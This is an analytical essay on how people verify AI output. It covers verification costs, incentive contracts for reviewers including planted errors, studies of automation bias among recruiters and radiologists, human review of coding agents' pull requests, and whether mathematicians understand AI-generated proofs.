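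An analyst who thinks only of her own time will skip the check, which is by far the worst choice for her employer. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a more general model. In it, workers who are neither lazy nor mistaken about the AI can still check too little, because their losses from a failure differ from the institution's. The model also makes the benefit of delegating proportional to the share of work delegated, so a worker does best to delegate everything or nothing, and a slight difference in checking skill can switch her from one to the other.

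AI output isn't worth checking at all if errors are rare enough. Lijo gives an example in which a checker takes 5 minutes on average to find an error if there is one. An error takes 10 minutes to fix if she finds it and 600 if she doesn't, so finding it saves 590. If the share of drafts with an error is q, her first minute of checking saves about q × 590/5 minutes, which is more than the minute she spends only if q is above about 0.85%.

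The checker stops checking when the chance of a remaining error falls to about 0.85%. While the AI's error rate is above that level, a better model mostly lets her stop sooner, and about as many errors get through as before. To be 95% confident that the AI's error rate is below 0.85%, she would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

Errors also do more damage when people build on them. Celik and Al-Hashimi use "verification debt" for the checking that people still have to do before they can rely on a result. In their account, an unchecked idea creates debt only once someone stops treating it as provisional and uses it in a later claim or decision. A chemist can safely spend weeks discussing an AI's explanation of why a catalyst works. But if she then designs a year of experiments around it, an error in the explanation could waste that year, and she may struggle to work out which of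 her later conclusions depended on it.

The comparison with debt is imperfect, because a borrower knows how much she owes, whereas an unchecked claim may turn out to be true and cause no problems. Celik and Al-Hashimi accept that researchers who tried to verify everything would never make progress. They recommend "decision gates" before major steps, where a named person either checks the claims the next step depends on or explicitly accepts the risk of not checking them.

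### A model of the whole economy

The break-even rule covers one person and one task. Catalini and colleagues extend the comparison to every task in an economy. They start with the cost to automate a task:

cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

Available knowledge includes public knowledge and companies' private data. As computing power and knowledge grow, this cost falls for every task. The cost to verify is different:

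cost to verify = wage × feedback delay ÷ experience

The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out whether an output was right. It is milliseconds for an error that stops a program from running and years for an investment. Experience lowers the cost of verification because an expert can often predict the result without waiting for it. A checker with twice another's experience and the same wage verifies at half the cost. If she earns three times the other's wage, her verification costs 50% more, so hiring the best experts doesn't always make verification cheaper.

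Firms automate a task when automation costs less than the human wage. They can afford to verify it when verification costs less than their budget for it, which depends on what the task is worth and how much they would have to pay if the task went wrong. These two conditions divide tasks into four zones. The table gives an example of each zone and made-up numbers for an economy of 100 tasks.

| Zone | Is AI cheaper than a person? | Is verification affordable? | Example | Tasks |
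|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Translating a well-tested program into another programming language | 40 |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Writing a ten-year corporate strategy | 30 |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Repairing a leaking pipe in an old house | 10 |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Building trust between two hostile governments | 20 |

The verifiable share is the proportion of tasks that AI can do cheaply and people can afford to verify, here 40%. The measurability gap is the share AI can do cheaply minus the share people can afford to verify, here 70% − 50%, or 20 percentage points. The gap is smaller than the runaway-risk zone because it also subtracts the ten tasks that people can afford to verify but AI can't yet do cheaply.

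Now suppose more computing power makes 20 more tasks cheap to automate, but people can afford to verify only 5 of them. The safe zone grows from 40 tasks to 45, while the runaway-risk zone grows from 30 to 45. Catalini and colleagues expect this kind of change because computing power can grow much faster than human experience. They also expect experience to shrink as AI takes over the routine work that juniors learn from.

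### How far to trust the model

Catalini and colleagues illustrate their theoretical model with hypothetical paths rather than estimates from data, so it can't show how large the verifiable share is today or how fast it is changing. Their formula for the cost to verify is also hard to take literally, because nobody pays an investor's full wage for seven years to verify one investment. They justify the long delay by treating it as the time during which the checker is liable for the outcome. But the cost of liability depends mainly on how likely a failure is and how much damage it would do. The formula includes neither, although potential damage does affect the budget.

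A more serious difficulty is how the model defines human verification. It counts any check a machine can carry out, such as running a test, as execution. Human verification is then whatever checking machines can't yet do, so the claim that some checking will always be left to people is partly true by definition. If machines took over 95% of today's checking, that claim would still hold, but the bottleneck might have almost disappeared. In Farsight's interview *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini himself says that AI keeps expanding what people can measure. He regards software as a special case because it has fast feedback and plenty of automated tests, but he expects legal due diligence and financial modelling to follow.

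The model also treats unverified work as adding nothing to productive output, even when agents do exactly what people wanted. But a correct translation is just as useful to its reader if nobody has checked it. Whether unverified work is worth having depends on how often it is wrong and how much damage the errors do. For the analyst, skipping the check was a bad idea at a failure rate of 30%. At a failure rate of 1%, an unchecked report would take 5 + 0.01 × 600 = 11 minutes on average, much less than the 60 she needs to write one.

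Sampling weakens the assumption further. Lijo's 352 clean drafts could justify leaving thousands of later ones unchecked, if the AI and the type of task stayed the same. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to sample, but they treat it as a way to ration scarce experts. Their model is most convincing for work like the corporate strategy, where results arrive too slowly for anyone to collect a useful sample.

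The economist Ajay Agrawal and co-authors also think people will remain essential, but they see human judgement as the scarce input. According to Catalini and colleagues' summary, Agrawal's group compares AI to a "bicycle for the mind". In this view, AI replaces the effort of carrying out a task, but people still have to notice what could be better and recognise a good result, and this judgement becomes more valuable as the tools improve. In the interview, Catalini dismisses the idea that judgement will protect people's jobs as "mostly cope". He and his colleagues argue that AI agents will increasingly acquire judgement too, and that someone who can judge one agent's work well may not have time to judge the work of a hundred.

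If Agrawal's group is right, organisations need people with better judgement, whereas if Catalini is right, they mainly need more hours of checking or faster ways to check. Both could be true of the same organisation. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that even with a perfect automatic check, people would still have to decide what the output should be, which favours Agrawal's side. Suppose a 100-hour project needs 10 hours of such decisions and 30 hours of human checking. Automating all the checking would cut the human work from 40 hours to 10, all of it spent on judgement.

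### What people say they check

The models are based on the assumption that people weigh the effort of checking. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 about what they do. Of the 890 people who gave usable answers to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did. Another 24% said they checked rarely or never.

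The reasons people gave fit the break-even rule fairly well. They checked work for clients, work they were responsible for and anything that could embarrass them. They didn't check when they used AI for entertainment or when they trusted it. Some thought checking would cancel out the time saved, and one wrote that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI".

The 75% figure probably overstates how much real checking people do. People tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are, and "checking" can mean anything from a quick reread to an hour of research. Only 25% mentioned comparing the output with another source, although others may have done so without mentioning it. A single researcher classified the answers, and the survey team came from the Ad Council Research Institute and Google, which sells AI products. The answers come from one country and are well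 over a year old, and habits may have changed as AI improved.

About 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they already knew. Checking this way saves a lot of time and catches obvious blunders. But like any filter that relies on how a text reads, it tends to miss errors in fluent writing on an unfamiliar subject.

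## Vigilance: why people check less as AI improves

People who check AI output only when it looks wrong will check less as AI improves, because less of it looks wrong. Checking less is sometimes the right choice. But weak checking has at least three causes, and a remedy for one may not fix the others.

### Three causes of weak checking

Suppose an AI drafts replies to customers who ask for refunds, and a reviewer approves one that promises the wrong amount. Perhaps she noticed the amount looked odd but assumed the AI was right. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People can also trust a machine too little. According to Knowable Magazine, radiologists who work with AI have to deal with unconscious biases that lead them to rely on it too much or to dismiss it when they shouldn't.

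Or perhaps she looked carefully at every amount and still missed the wrong one, because she had hardly seen an error all week. In a 2005 study of this rare-target effect, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport screeners look for weapons in bags. People missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything tend to stop searching sooner. They still miss fewer targets in total when targets are rare. At those rates, a person searching 1,000 images would miss about 35 tools if half of the images contained one, but about 3 if one in a hundred did.

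She may also have approved the reply without reading it, because she expected it to be right and had other work to do. This is rational neglect, which means skipping a check because the expected benefit doesn't justify the time and effort.

Higher pay may persuade a reviewer who skips checks to do them. It will probably help much less if she trusts the AI or is already searching for errors as hard as she can. An employer can't easily tell these cases apart, because in each one its records show an approved reply with an error in it.

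### The contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School have worked out what rational neglect does to an employer that pays people to check AI. They call the result the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version, which rests on five premises:

1. The AI makes errors rarely, and the reviewer can't tell in advance which outputs contain them.
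2. Checking an output costs her effort.
3. The employer can't see how much effort she makes, so it pays her according to whether the finished output is correct.
4. She makes the effort only if it raises her expected pay by at least as much as it costs her.
5. Her pay for an item can't be negative.

Therefore the pay needed to keep her checking rises without limit as the AI's errors disappear.

Suppose the employer pays a fixed reward for each correct item. Checking affects her pay only when the AI has made an error and she catches it, so she checks if

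reward ≥ cost of effort ÷ (share of errors caught × error rate)

If checking an item costs a reviewer $2 of effort and catches 80% of errors, the reward has to be at least 2 ÷ (0.8 × 0.1) = $25 an item when the error rate is 10%, and at least $250 when it is 1%. This agrees with Yin and colleagues' theorem for fixed rewards, in which the expected payment is at least a constant divided by the error rate.

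Almost all of that money pays for the AI's accuracy rather than the reviewer's work. At a 1% error rate and $250 an item, a reviewer who approved everything unread would still earn an average of $247.50 an item. Checking would raise her average to $249.50, a gain of $2 that just covers her $2 of effort.

More elaborate bonuses, such as a prize for a perfect month, don't remove the problem. Yin and colleagues prove that expected pay has to rise without limit as the error rate falls, under any rule that rewards only the accuracy of the finished work. But the minimum pay they prove for all such rules rises much more slowly than the minimum for a fixed reward. When the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the minimum for a fixed reward increases tenfold, while the general minimum doubles if the reviewer cares only about her average pay.

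The ban on negative pay matters. If the employer could fine the reviewer $250 for each error she missed, she would check even at a 1% error rate, and the fines would cost her an average of only 50 cents an item. A fee of $2.50 an item would then cover both her effort and her fines. Few people would accept such a job, because a single missed error would wipe out the fees for a hundred items. But a doctor who could lose her licence over a serious mistake already faces a similar penalty, so the paradox is probably weaker in medicine than in data labelling.

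Most employers don't pay staff for each correct item. For salaried staff, the main lesson of the paradox is that careful checking of a reliable AI produces almost nothing a manager can see. A Knowledge at Wharton article on the research adds, without offering evidence, that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. It also says a rational employer might respond to the paradox by adopting better AI later or less widely, relying on AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

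### Paying for the errors people catch

An employer can avoid the paradox by paying for each error caught. At a 1% error rate, the reviewer still needs $250 per error caught to make checking worthwhile. But she catches an error in only 0.8% of items, so the employer pays an average of $2 an item, which equals the cost of her effort. Yin and colleagues' theorems don't rule this out, because they cover only payments that depend on whether the finished output is right. A payment per error caught also depends on whether the AI's original output was wrong.

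Yin and colleagues recommend a variation in which the employer replaces the AI's output with a wrong one in a small, random share of items and pays the reviewer a bonus for each planted error she corrects. She can't tell which items were changed, so she has a reason to check them all. The table compares the three methods for the same reviewer, with planted errors in 5% of items.

| What the employer pays for | Reward at 10% errors | Average pay per item | Reward at 1% errors | Average pay per item |
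|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each correct item | $25 | $24.50 | $250 | $249.50 |
| Each error caught | $25 | $2 | $250 | $2 |
| Each planted error caught | $50 | $2 | $50 | $2 |

Paying for real errors has practical drawbacks. The employer has to confirm each error, or the reviewer could profit by "correcting" things that were right. At a 1% error rate, she would also review an average of 125 items between payments, and the employer would have to raise the reward each time the AI improved. Planted errors avoid these problems because the employer already knows the right answers and decides how often the errors appear. They may also reduce the rare-target effect by making errors less rare. Airport security similarly projects images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags.

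Planted errors take up some of the reviewer's time, and they work only if she can't recognise them. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's own past mistakes, which look more natural than invented ones. In tests on a political survey and a set of protein data, their method reached the same statistical precision as existing methods for 70% to 80% less money. But they simulated the workers, using an assumed formula for how effort responds to pay. Real reviewers might resent planted errors or learn to spot them.

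The paradox also weakens if the AI fails in predictable places. Suppose its error rate is 1% overall, but all the errors fall in a tenth of the items, and the reviewer can recognise those items. Their error rate is 10%, so a reward of $25 is enough, and she can ignore the rest. Knowledge at Wharton therefore advises organisations to prefer AI that is reliably strong at some tasks and reliably weak at others.

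### When less checking is the right choice

An employer might not want its reviewers to check everything even if it could get them to, because checking stops being worthwhile once errors are rare enough, as in Lijo's example. For the refund reviewer, catching an error costs $25 in effort when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and $250 when it is wrong 1% of the time. If fixing a wrong refund costs the company $100, a reviewer who stops checking as the AI improves may be doing what her employer should want.

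Customers may be better off too. If an AI gets 10% of replies wrong and a reviewer catches 80% of those errors, 2% of replies go out wrong. If the AI then improves and the reviewer stops checking, customers receive more wrong replies only if the AI's error rate is still above 2%. They would therefore be worse off if the error rate fell to 5%, but better off if it fell to 1%.

Total harm depends on volume as well as on the error rate. A company that sends 1,000 replies with 2% of them wrong makes 20 errors. If a better AI halves the error rate and the company triples its volume, it makes 30 errors, but it also sends 2,970 correct replies instead of 980. The extra errors are a good reason to prepare for more complaints, but a weaker reason to check every reply. The value of checking a reply depends on how likely it is to be wrong and how much harm an error would do, and neither necessarily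 rises with volume. Volume matters more if the extra output has little value, or if errors accumulate in one place, such as a software project where flaws can interact.

Rare, expensive errors are a better argument for checking. Suppose 99 errors in 100 cost $100 each and the other one costs $1 million. The average error then costs about $10,100, so it is well worth spending $250 to catch one. But a reviewer who has seen 50 errors has a 60% chance of never having seen a $1 million one. If she hasn't, she will infer from experience that errors are cheap and check too little, even if she weighs the costs honestly.

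### Recruiters given better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether better AI makes people less attentive. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters from a freelancing platform each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and judged whether each applicant's mathematical ability was above a set threshold. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. The recruiters received their usual hourly wage, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

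Dell'Acqua randomly gave the recruiters no AI or one of three AIs, and told them how accurate theirs was. They judged four applications without help and another eight with their AI, learning after each whether they had been right. The results come from the last 32 applications, which they judged without feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figures below are approximate because they combine the average for recruiters without AI with estimated differences for the other groups.

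| AI the recruiter received | Followed its advice | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| Worse AI (75% accurate) | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| Better AI (85% accurate) | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Near-perfect AI (over 99% accurate) | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters with the better AI spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the worse one, a statistically significant difference. Dell'Acqua concludes that high-quality AI led them to "fall asleep at the wheel". But recruiters with the better AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so it seems at least as accurate to say that the worse AI made people look harder than usual.

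The evidence that this affected their decisions is weaker. The one-point difference in correct decisions between recruiters with the better and the worse AI could easily be chance. On a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, those with the worse AI did better by about 0.2 points, which is borderline statistically significant. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the time result. He also points out that the instructions praised the two AIs in different words, which may have influenced recruiters more than the percentages did.

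Collins's main objection is that the recruiters with the better AI did not defer to it enough. If they had followed every recommendation, they would have been right 85% of the time instead of 74%. The problem was clearer among recruiters with the near-perfect AI, who knew that it was right more than 99% of the time but still overruled it often enough to bring their accuracy down to 85%.

Dell'Acqua's theoretical model helps explain why vigilance didn't help more. In the model, combined results are worst when the AI is of middling quality, because people do all the work themselves if the AI is useless and don't need to do any if it is perfect. But the model assumes that a person who makes the effort always gets the answer right. The recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time, less often than either the better or the worse AI, so paying more attention could add little. Vigilance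 is more valuable when the person knows something the AI doesn't. Consistent with this, more experienced recruiters gained more from the worse AI.

### Radiologists who misjudge what AI adds

Radiologists often know things the AI doesn't. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw contextual information the AI lacked, such as a patient's history. On average, the contextual information improved their performance, but the AI's predictions did not. Hundreds of radiologists took part, and the AI alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of them, according to Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, which summarises a discussion with Moehring and Cachon.

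The radiologists moved their assessments towards the AI's predictions, but gave those predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated the predictions as independent evidence, although they and the AI had usually looked at the same image.

A made-up case shows why the second mistake matters. Suppose one patient in ten has a disease, and a shadow on the X-ray triples the odds of having it. When the radiologist sees the shadow, the odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. The AI then flags the same shadow. If she counts the flag as new evidence, she triples the odds again to 9:9, or 50%. The probability is still 25%, because the flag gave her no new information.

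More vigilance wouldn't correct this, because a radiologist can study every image closely and still do a poor job of combining her opinion with the AI's. She needs to know when the AI has seen something she hasn't. Knowing when to rely on the AI and when to step in is what Cachon calls a "third skill", alongside reviewing the AI's output and fixing it. Moehring suggests that a slightly weaker AI could produce better results if it used information the radiologist didn't already have.

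The recruiters and radiologists fit a pattern from older research. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to beat the better of the two when that was the person, but fall short when it was the AI. If that still holds, people will worsen the results on more tasks as AI overtakes them. But those experiments predate today's agents. The radiology paper was revised in August 2026 but first appeared in 2023, so its AI is also old. Its result is even less favourable, since radiologists with AI did no better than radiologists without it.

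### How people review agents' pull requests

Software projects' public review records show how people check AI outside experiments. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) covers 33,596 pull requests that agents made to popular public projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Of the requests that were merged, 57.7% were merged within six minutes of opening. Those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours to merge.

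A six-minute merge may still follow a careful review, because the time is counted only from when the request is opened. Some agents open requests through the account of the developer who launched them, and she may have read the code beforehand. Bots also merge some requests automatically. Practice varies between projects too, which account for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' requests take to resolve, even after Russo allows for the agent, the size of the change and other observable differences.

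The mid-2025 figures may also describe a passing phase. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) followed public projects for longer. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests from agents had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14%, the usual rate for requests written by people. Developers seem to have often merged agents' work unchecked at first, then begun to treat it much like people's work.

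*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in the first seven months of 2025. Reviewers approved 30.1% of requests in the earlier half of their review period and 36.8% in the later half. Their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects didn't rise, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient with everyone.

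Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload explains this better than justified trust does, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would still have inspected the code as closely. The falling number of comments is weak evidence of less careful inspection. Reviewers comment mostly on things they want changed, so better code would attract fewer comments even from someone who read every line. The agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge they had no direct measure of code quality. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also finds that reviewers approve more agent requests as they gain experience, but it uses the same dataset, so it isn't independent confirmation.

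The Carnegie Mellon and habituation findings can both be true, because one concerns how many requests get a review and the other how strict the reviews are. Suppose people once reviewed 50 of every 100 agent requests and caught 60% of the errors in those, and now review 86 but catch only 40%. The share of all errors caught would have risen from 30% to 34%, even though each reviewer had become laxer. The timing also differs, since most of the fall in unreviewed merges came after Yu and colleagues' data end.

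A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as a review. The Carnegie Mellon team found that the developer who launched the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent pull requests, while the comparable figure for human ones was 21.5%. The developer didn't write the code, so she can look at it with fresh eyes, and it is reasonable to count her as a reviewer. But she chose the task, wrote the instructions and probably wants the change merged, so it is just as reasonable to count her as the author. The choice can reverse the result, as these made-up figures show:

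| Who examined the request | Agent requests | Human requests |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the launcher or author | 45% | 65% |
| Only the launcher or author | 40% | 20% |
| Nobody | 15% | 15% |
| Reviewed, if the launcher counts as a reviewer | 85% | 65% |
| Reviewed, if the launcher counts as the author | 45% | 65% |

In the same records, agents' code gets either more or less independent review than people's code, depending on whether review by the person who launched the agent counts as independent. Which count is more useful depends on the purpose of the review. The person who launched the agent can catch a plain bug as well as anyone, but she is less likely to notice that the project never needed the feature she asked for.

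Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, avoid part of this difficulty by studying outside contributors who could not merge their own work. In data from June and July 2025, the odds that a person reviewed such a contributor's request were 63.7% lower if an agent had written it. If people reviewed 72% of human-written requests, for example, that reduction would mean they reviewed about 48% of agent-written ones.

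The study also covers requests that change both a program and the files that control how it is built and released, where a mistake can affect the whole running system. Between 43% and 56% of these requests from agents went through without outside review, in a median of under 31 minutes. If reviewers were saving their attention for the riskiest changes, they should have reviewed these combined changes more often than changes to the program alone. They did in one of the two datasets (53% compared with 48%), but in the other they reviewed them much less often (36% compared with 53%).

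## Comprehension: what is lost when a correct result is not understood

A reviewer can know that an output is correct without understanding it. Sometimes she loses nothing as a result, but sometimes she loses most of the output's potential value.

### Results that work without an explanation

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899. Nobody knew how it worked until 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. People could treat headaches without knowing this, but the discovery let researchers design drugs that acted on the mechanism more selectively. One of those drugs, Vioxx, raised the risk of heart attacks and left the market in 2004, so understanding the mechanism didn't remove the need for trials.

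Suppose a coding agent writes a payroll program that passes all its tests. The company can use it to pay its staff as long as the rules stay the same. When the tax law changes, someone has to find every part that depends on the old rule. If nobody on the team understands the program, they have to study it from scratch or trust an agent to change it.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Someone who read a line every five seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need twelve years to finish. But many published theorems assume that the hypothesis is true, and mathematicians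 can now drop that assumption without reading the proof.

People can use a result they don't understand as far as the check on it reaches, and that distance varies a great deal:

| Output | What the check covers | What still takes understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked theorem | Every case the theorem describes | Proving related theorems by the same method |
| Tested program | The behaviour somebody thought to test | Changing it, or repairing an unexpected failure |
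| Drug that passed its trials | Patients similar to those in the trials | Designing better drugs, or predicting effects in other patients |

### How experts read OpenAI's proofs

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released AI-written papers on 372 mathematical problems, after trying its model on about 4,000. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved, and that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate. Four days later, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI checking tool found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. The main conclusions survived, but OpenAI's internal reviewers had missed all eleven mistakes.

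One of the certified proofs settles the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns large sets of equations of the form x − y = b, in which the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The conjecture states that even if some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding values that satisfy just 1% of them is NP-hard, which means no fast method exists unless thousands of other apparently intractable problems have fast solutions too.

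The day after the release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. On the first night she found the paper so badly written that it was "impossible to read it without AI help". It cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and it centred on a recursive code that she called "some alien craziness".

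She then spent nearly all her time on the proof for several weeks, working with Khot, Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer, other colleagues and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. By 30 October she had given two talks on it and probably understood it as well as anyone, Aaronson writes in *Podcast about the Topic* (2026). In the summary of a third talk she described the alien code as "Hadamard with a noise test", relating it to a standard tool in her field that her audience already knew. She had also picked out smaller ideas that might be useful elsewhere, including a quadratic expression that behaves like a linear one.

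OpenAI's model used an average of about three hours of computing on each problem. If three experts worked full time for three weeks on the Unique Games proof, they spent 360 hours. At that rate, all 372 problems would take about 134,000 hours, or 67 working years. Mathematicians could collectively find that much time, and many of the proofs are probably easier. But only a few people know any given problem as well as Moshkovitz knew hers, and new results keep arriving. Before the end of October, an OpenAI model refuted another central conjecture in her field, the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

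The right background can help an expert understand a result much faster. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of first responses, Roman Sauer recognises his own favourite technique in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. The technique replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer spotted it within about two days, whereas a reader who had never seen it would have had to learn it from the AI's paper.

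*Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (Hollom, 2026) describes how a group of researchers made an AI proof readable within thirty days. The conjecture is that, given any number of arrows of length at most 1 in any number of dimensions, one can always reverse some of them so that their sum stays within a fixed distance C of zero along every axis. The first AI proof was highly technical and gave a C of about 7.5, which a second team reduced to about 6.9. Karingula and Lovett then found a much more elementary proof, also with AI assistance, and Hollom rewrote it for a wider audience. Hollom's version proves a weaker theorem, with a C of about 31, but Hollom presents it because the argument is easier to follow.

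Some of this work was necessary only because the AI's papers were so hard to read. When one of Anthropic's models found the key idea for faster solutions to two classic computing problems, the company instead offered to pay two experts, Virginia Williams and Josh Alman, to write up and announce a digested version. Aaronson sees drawbacks in both approaches. OpenAI's approach sets off a race to explain messy proofs for little credit, while Anthropic's lets a company choose which mathematicians announce its discoveries. People can also divide the work with AI from the start. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) describes one proof for which the researchers wrote the paper and the formal theorem statements themselves, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex produced the formal proofs under their supervision.

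### Whether mathematics is worth much without understanding

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston argued that the purpose of mathematics is to advance human understanding, and that proving theorems is only one part of this. He discussed the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring countries share one. Thurston thought the proof was controversial because people wanted one that a person could understand, and that the controversy had little to do with whether the theorem was true.

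Thurston also described what happened when he proved theorems faster than others could absorb them. In the 1970s he solved several major problems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, but his write-ups demanded a lot of background. Within a few years most people had left the field, although he believed many good questions remained. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into explaining how he thought, and many others joined in. This is one person's recollection, but OpenAI's release could drive people away from many fields at once.

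In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. Human mathematicians substantially improved on its result within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine (2026).

Proof checkers have also separated being convinced of a result from understanding it. In *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* (2012), the mathematician Cathy O'Neil wrote that an argument is a proof only if it can readily convince other mathematicians, and that convincing them is the author's job. At the time, an author could convince them only by getting people to follow the argument. A Lean certificate can convince a mathematician who hasn't followed any of the argument, so it could meet O'Neil's standard without meeting Thurston's.

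People can use a correct result without understanding its proof, and mathematicians have always cited theorems whose proofs they haven't read. Over two decades, researchers showed that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately if the Unique Games Conjecture is true. A correct proof of the conjecture turned all those conditional results into theorems at once, and someone who designs delivery routes or chip layouts can benefit from knowing which improvements not to look for. But in the past, mathematicians who hadn't read a proof could usually ask someone who had whether the method would also work under slightly different conditions, which they can't do if nobody has understood the proof.

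How much this matters depends on whether the result or the method behind it is worth more. One of OpenAI's results is a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, a calculation that phones and medical scanners do constantly. It improves the old running time of n log n by reducing the exponent on the logarithm from 1 to about 0.9999999999999, which no one will notice in a phone. The algorithm is valuable because it breaks a barrier that had stood since the 1960s, and other people could perhaps use the same idea to break it by more. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, but expects that people who understood the ideas would eventually find some. Thurston's argument seems right for results like these, but it is much weaker for a drug, a weather forecast or a program that nobody will need to change.

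Aaronson notes that one way out is to leave the understanding to AI as well. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) offers some evidence that AI can do part of it. For 38 of OpenAI's 372 problems, Xie had an AI read the papers and extract up to about three potentially reusable ideas from each. One was a lemma from a paper on computer circuits with three layers of gates. Xie reports a further theorem that uses the lemma to extend the paper's result to any fixed number of layers. But this is a single success, and Xie chose the 38 problems for their prominence and did not verify the proofs.

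### A conference that tests its authors

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. In *Explaining the New Policies*, its committee observes that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. The committee worries that people who write such papers would give talks and be unable to answer basic questions. Experimental rules for the 2027 conference limit each author to five submissions. Submissions are public, name their authors, and must include a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it.

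STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a 20 to 30 minute video of a human author presenting the paper. Authors may make the slides with AI, but the talk should reflect their own understanding. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits.

In November 2026 STOC listed 1,665 papers, about twice the roughly 800 submitted in each of the two previous years. The committee had expected between 1,200 and 1,600, and possibly many more without new rules. Submissions exceeded that range despite the rules, though there might have been even more without them. The video test at least takes little time. Watching all 1,665 videos at 25 minutes each would take 694 hours, or about seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members, which is less than it can take to check one difficult proof.

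Rejecting a correct theorem because its author explains it badly doesn't stop other researchers from reading it, since STOC's *Call for Papers* requires authors to post every submission on the preprint server arXiv, which has its own cap on papers. The conference has to ration time on its programme, and a talk by someone who doesn't understand the result is a poor use of that time. A more serious weakness than rejecting correct theorems is that an author could memorise a script an AI wrote. Reviewers would learn more by asking questions live, but that would take far more of their time.

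### Comprehension debt in software

Software teams face a similar problem called comprehension debt, which is the understanding of their own code that they have skipped and may have to acquire later. It differs from the verification debt that Celik and Al-Hashimi describe because it can remain even if every test passes.

The debt builds up because writing code used to produce understanding as a by-product. A developer who wrote a change by hand had to work out how it fitted the rest of the program, and the colleague who reviewed it learned some of this too. Agarwal and colleagues note that teams have long used code review to share knowledge and introduce new members to a project, as well as to find defects. If an agent writes the change and a developer only skims it, no one on the team learns how it fits the rest of the program.

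Good documentation may not fill the gap. Peter Naur's 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building* describes a team that took over a compiler, a program that translates code into a form machines can run. The team had the full code, extensive notes and advice from the original developers. Several of its proposed changes would still have ruined the design, and the original developers saw at once how to do the same things simply. Naur concluded that the most important knowledge about a program is held by the people who built it. If an AI agent built the program, no person may ever have had that knowledge.

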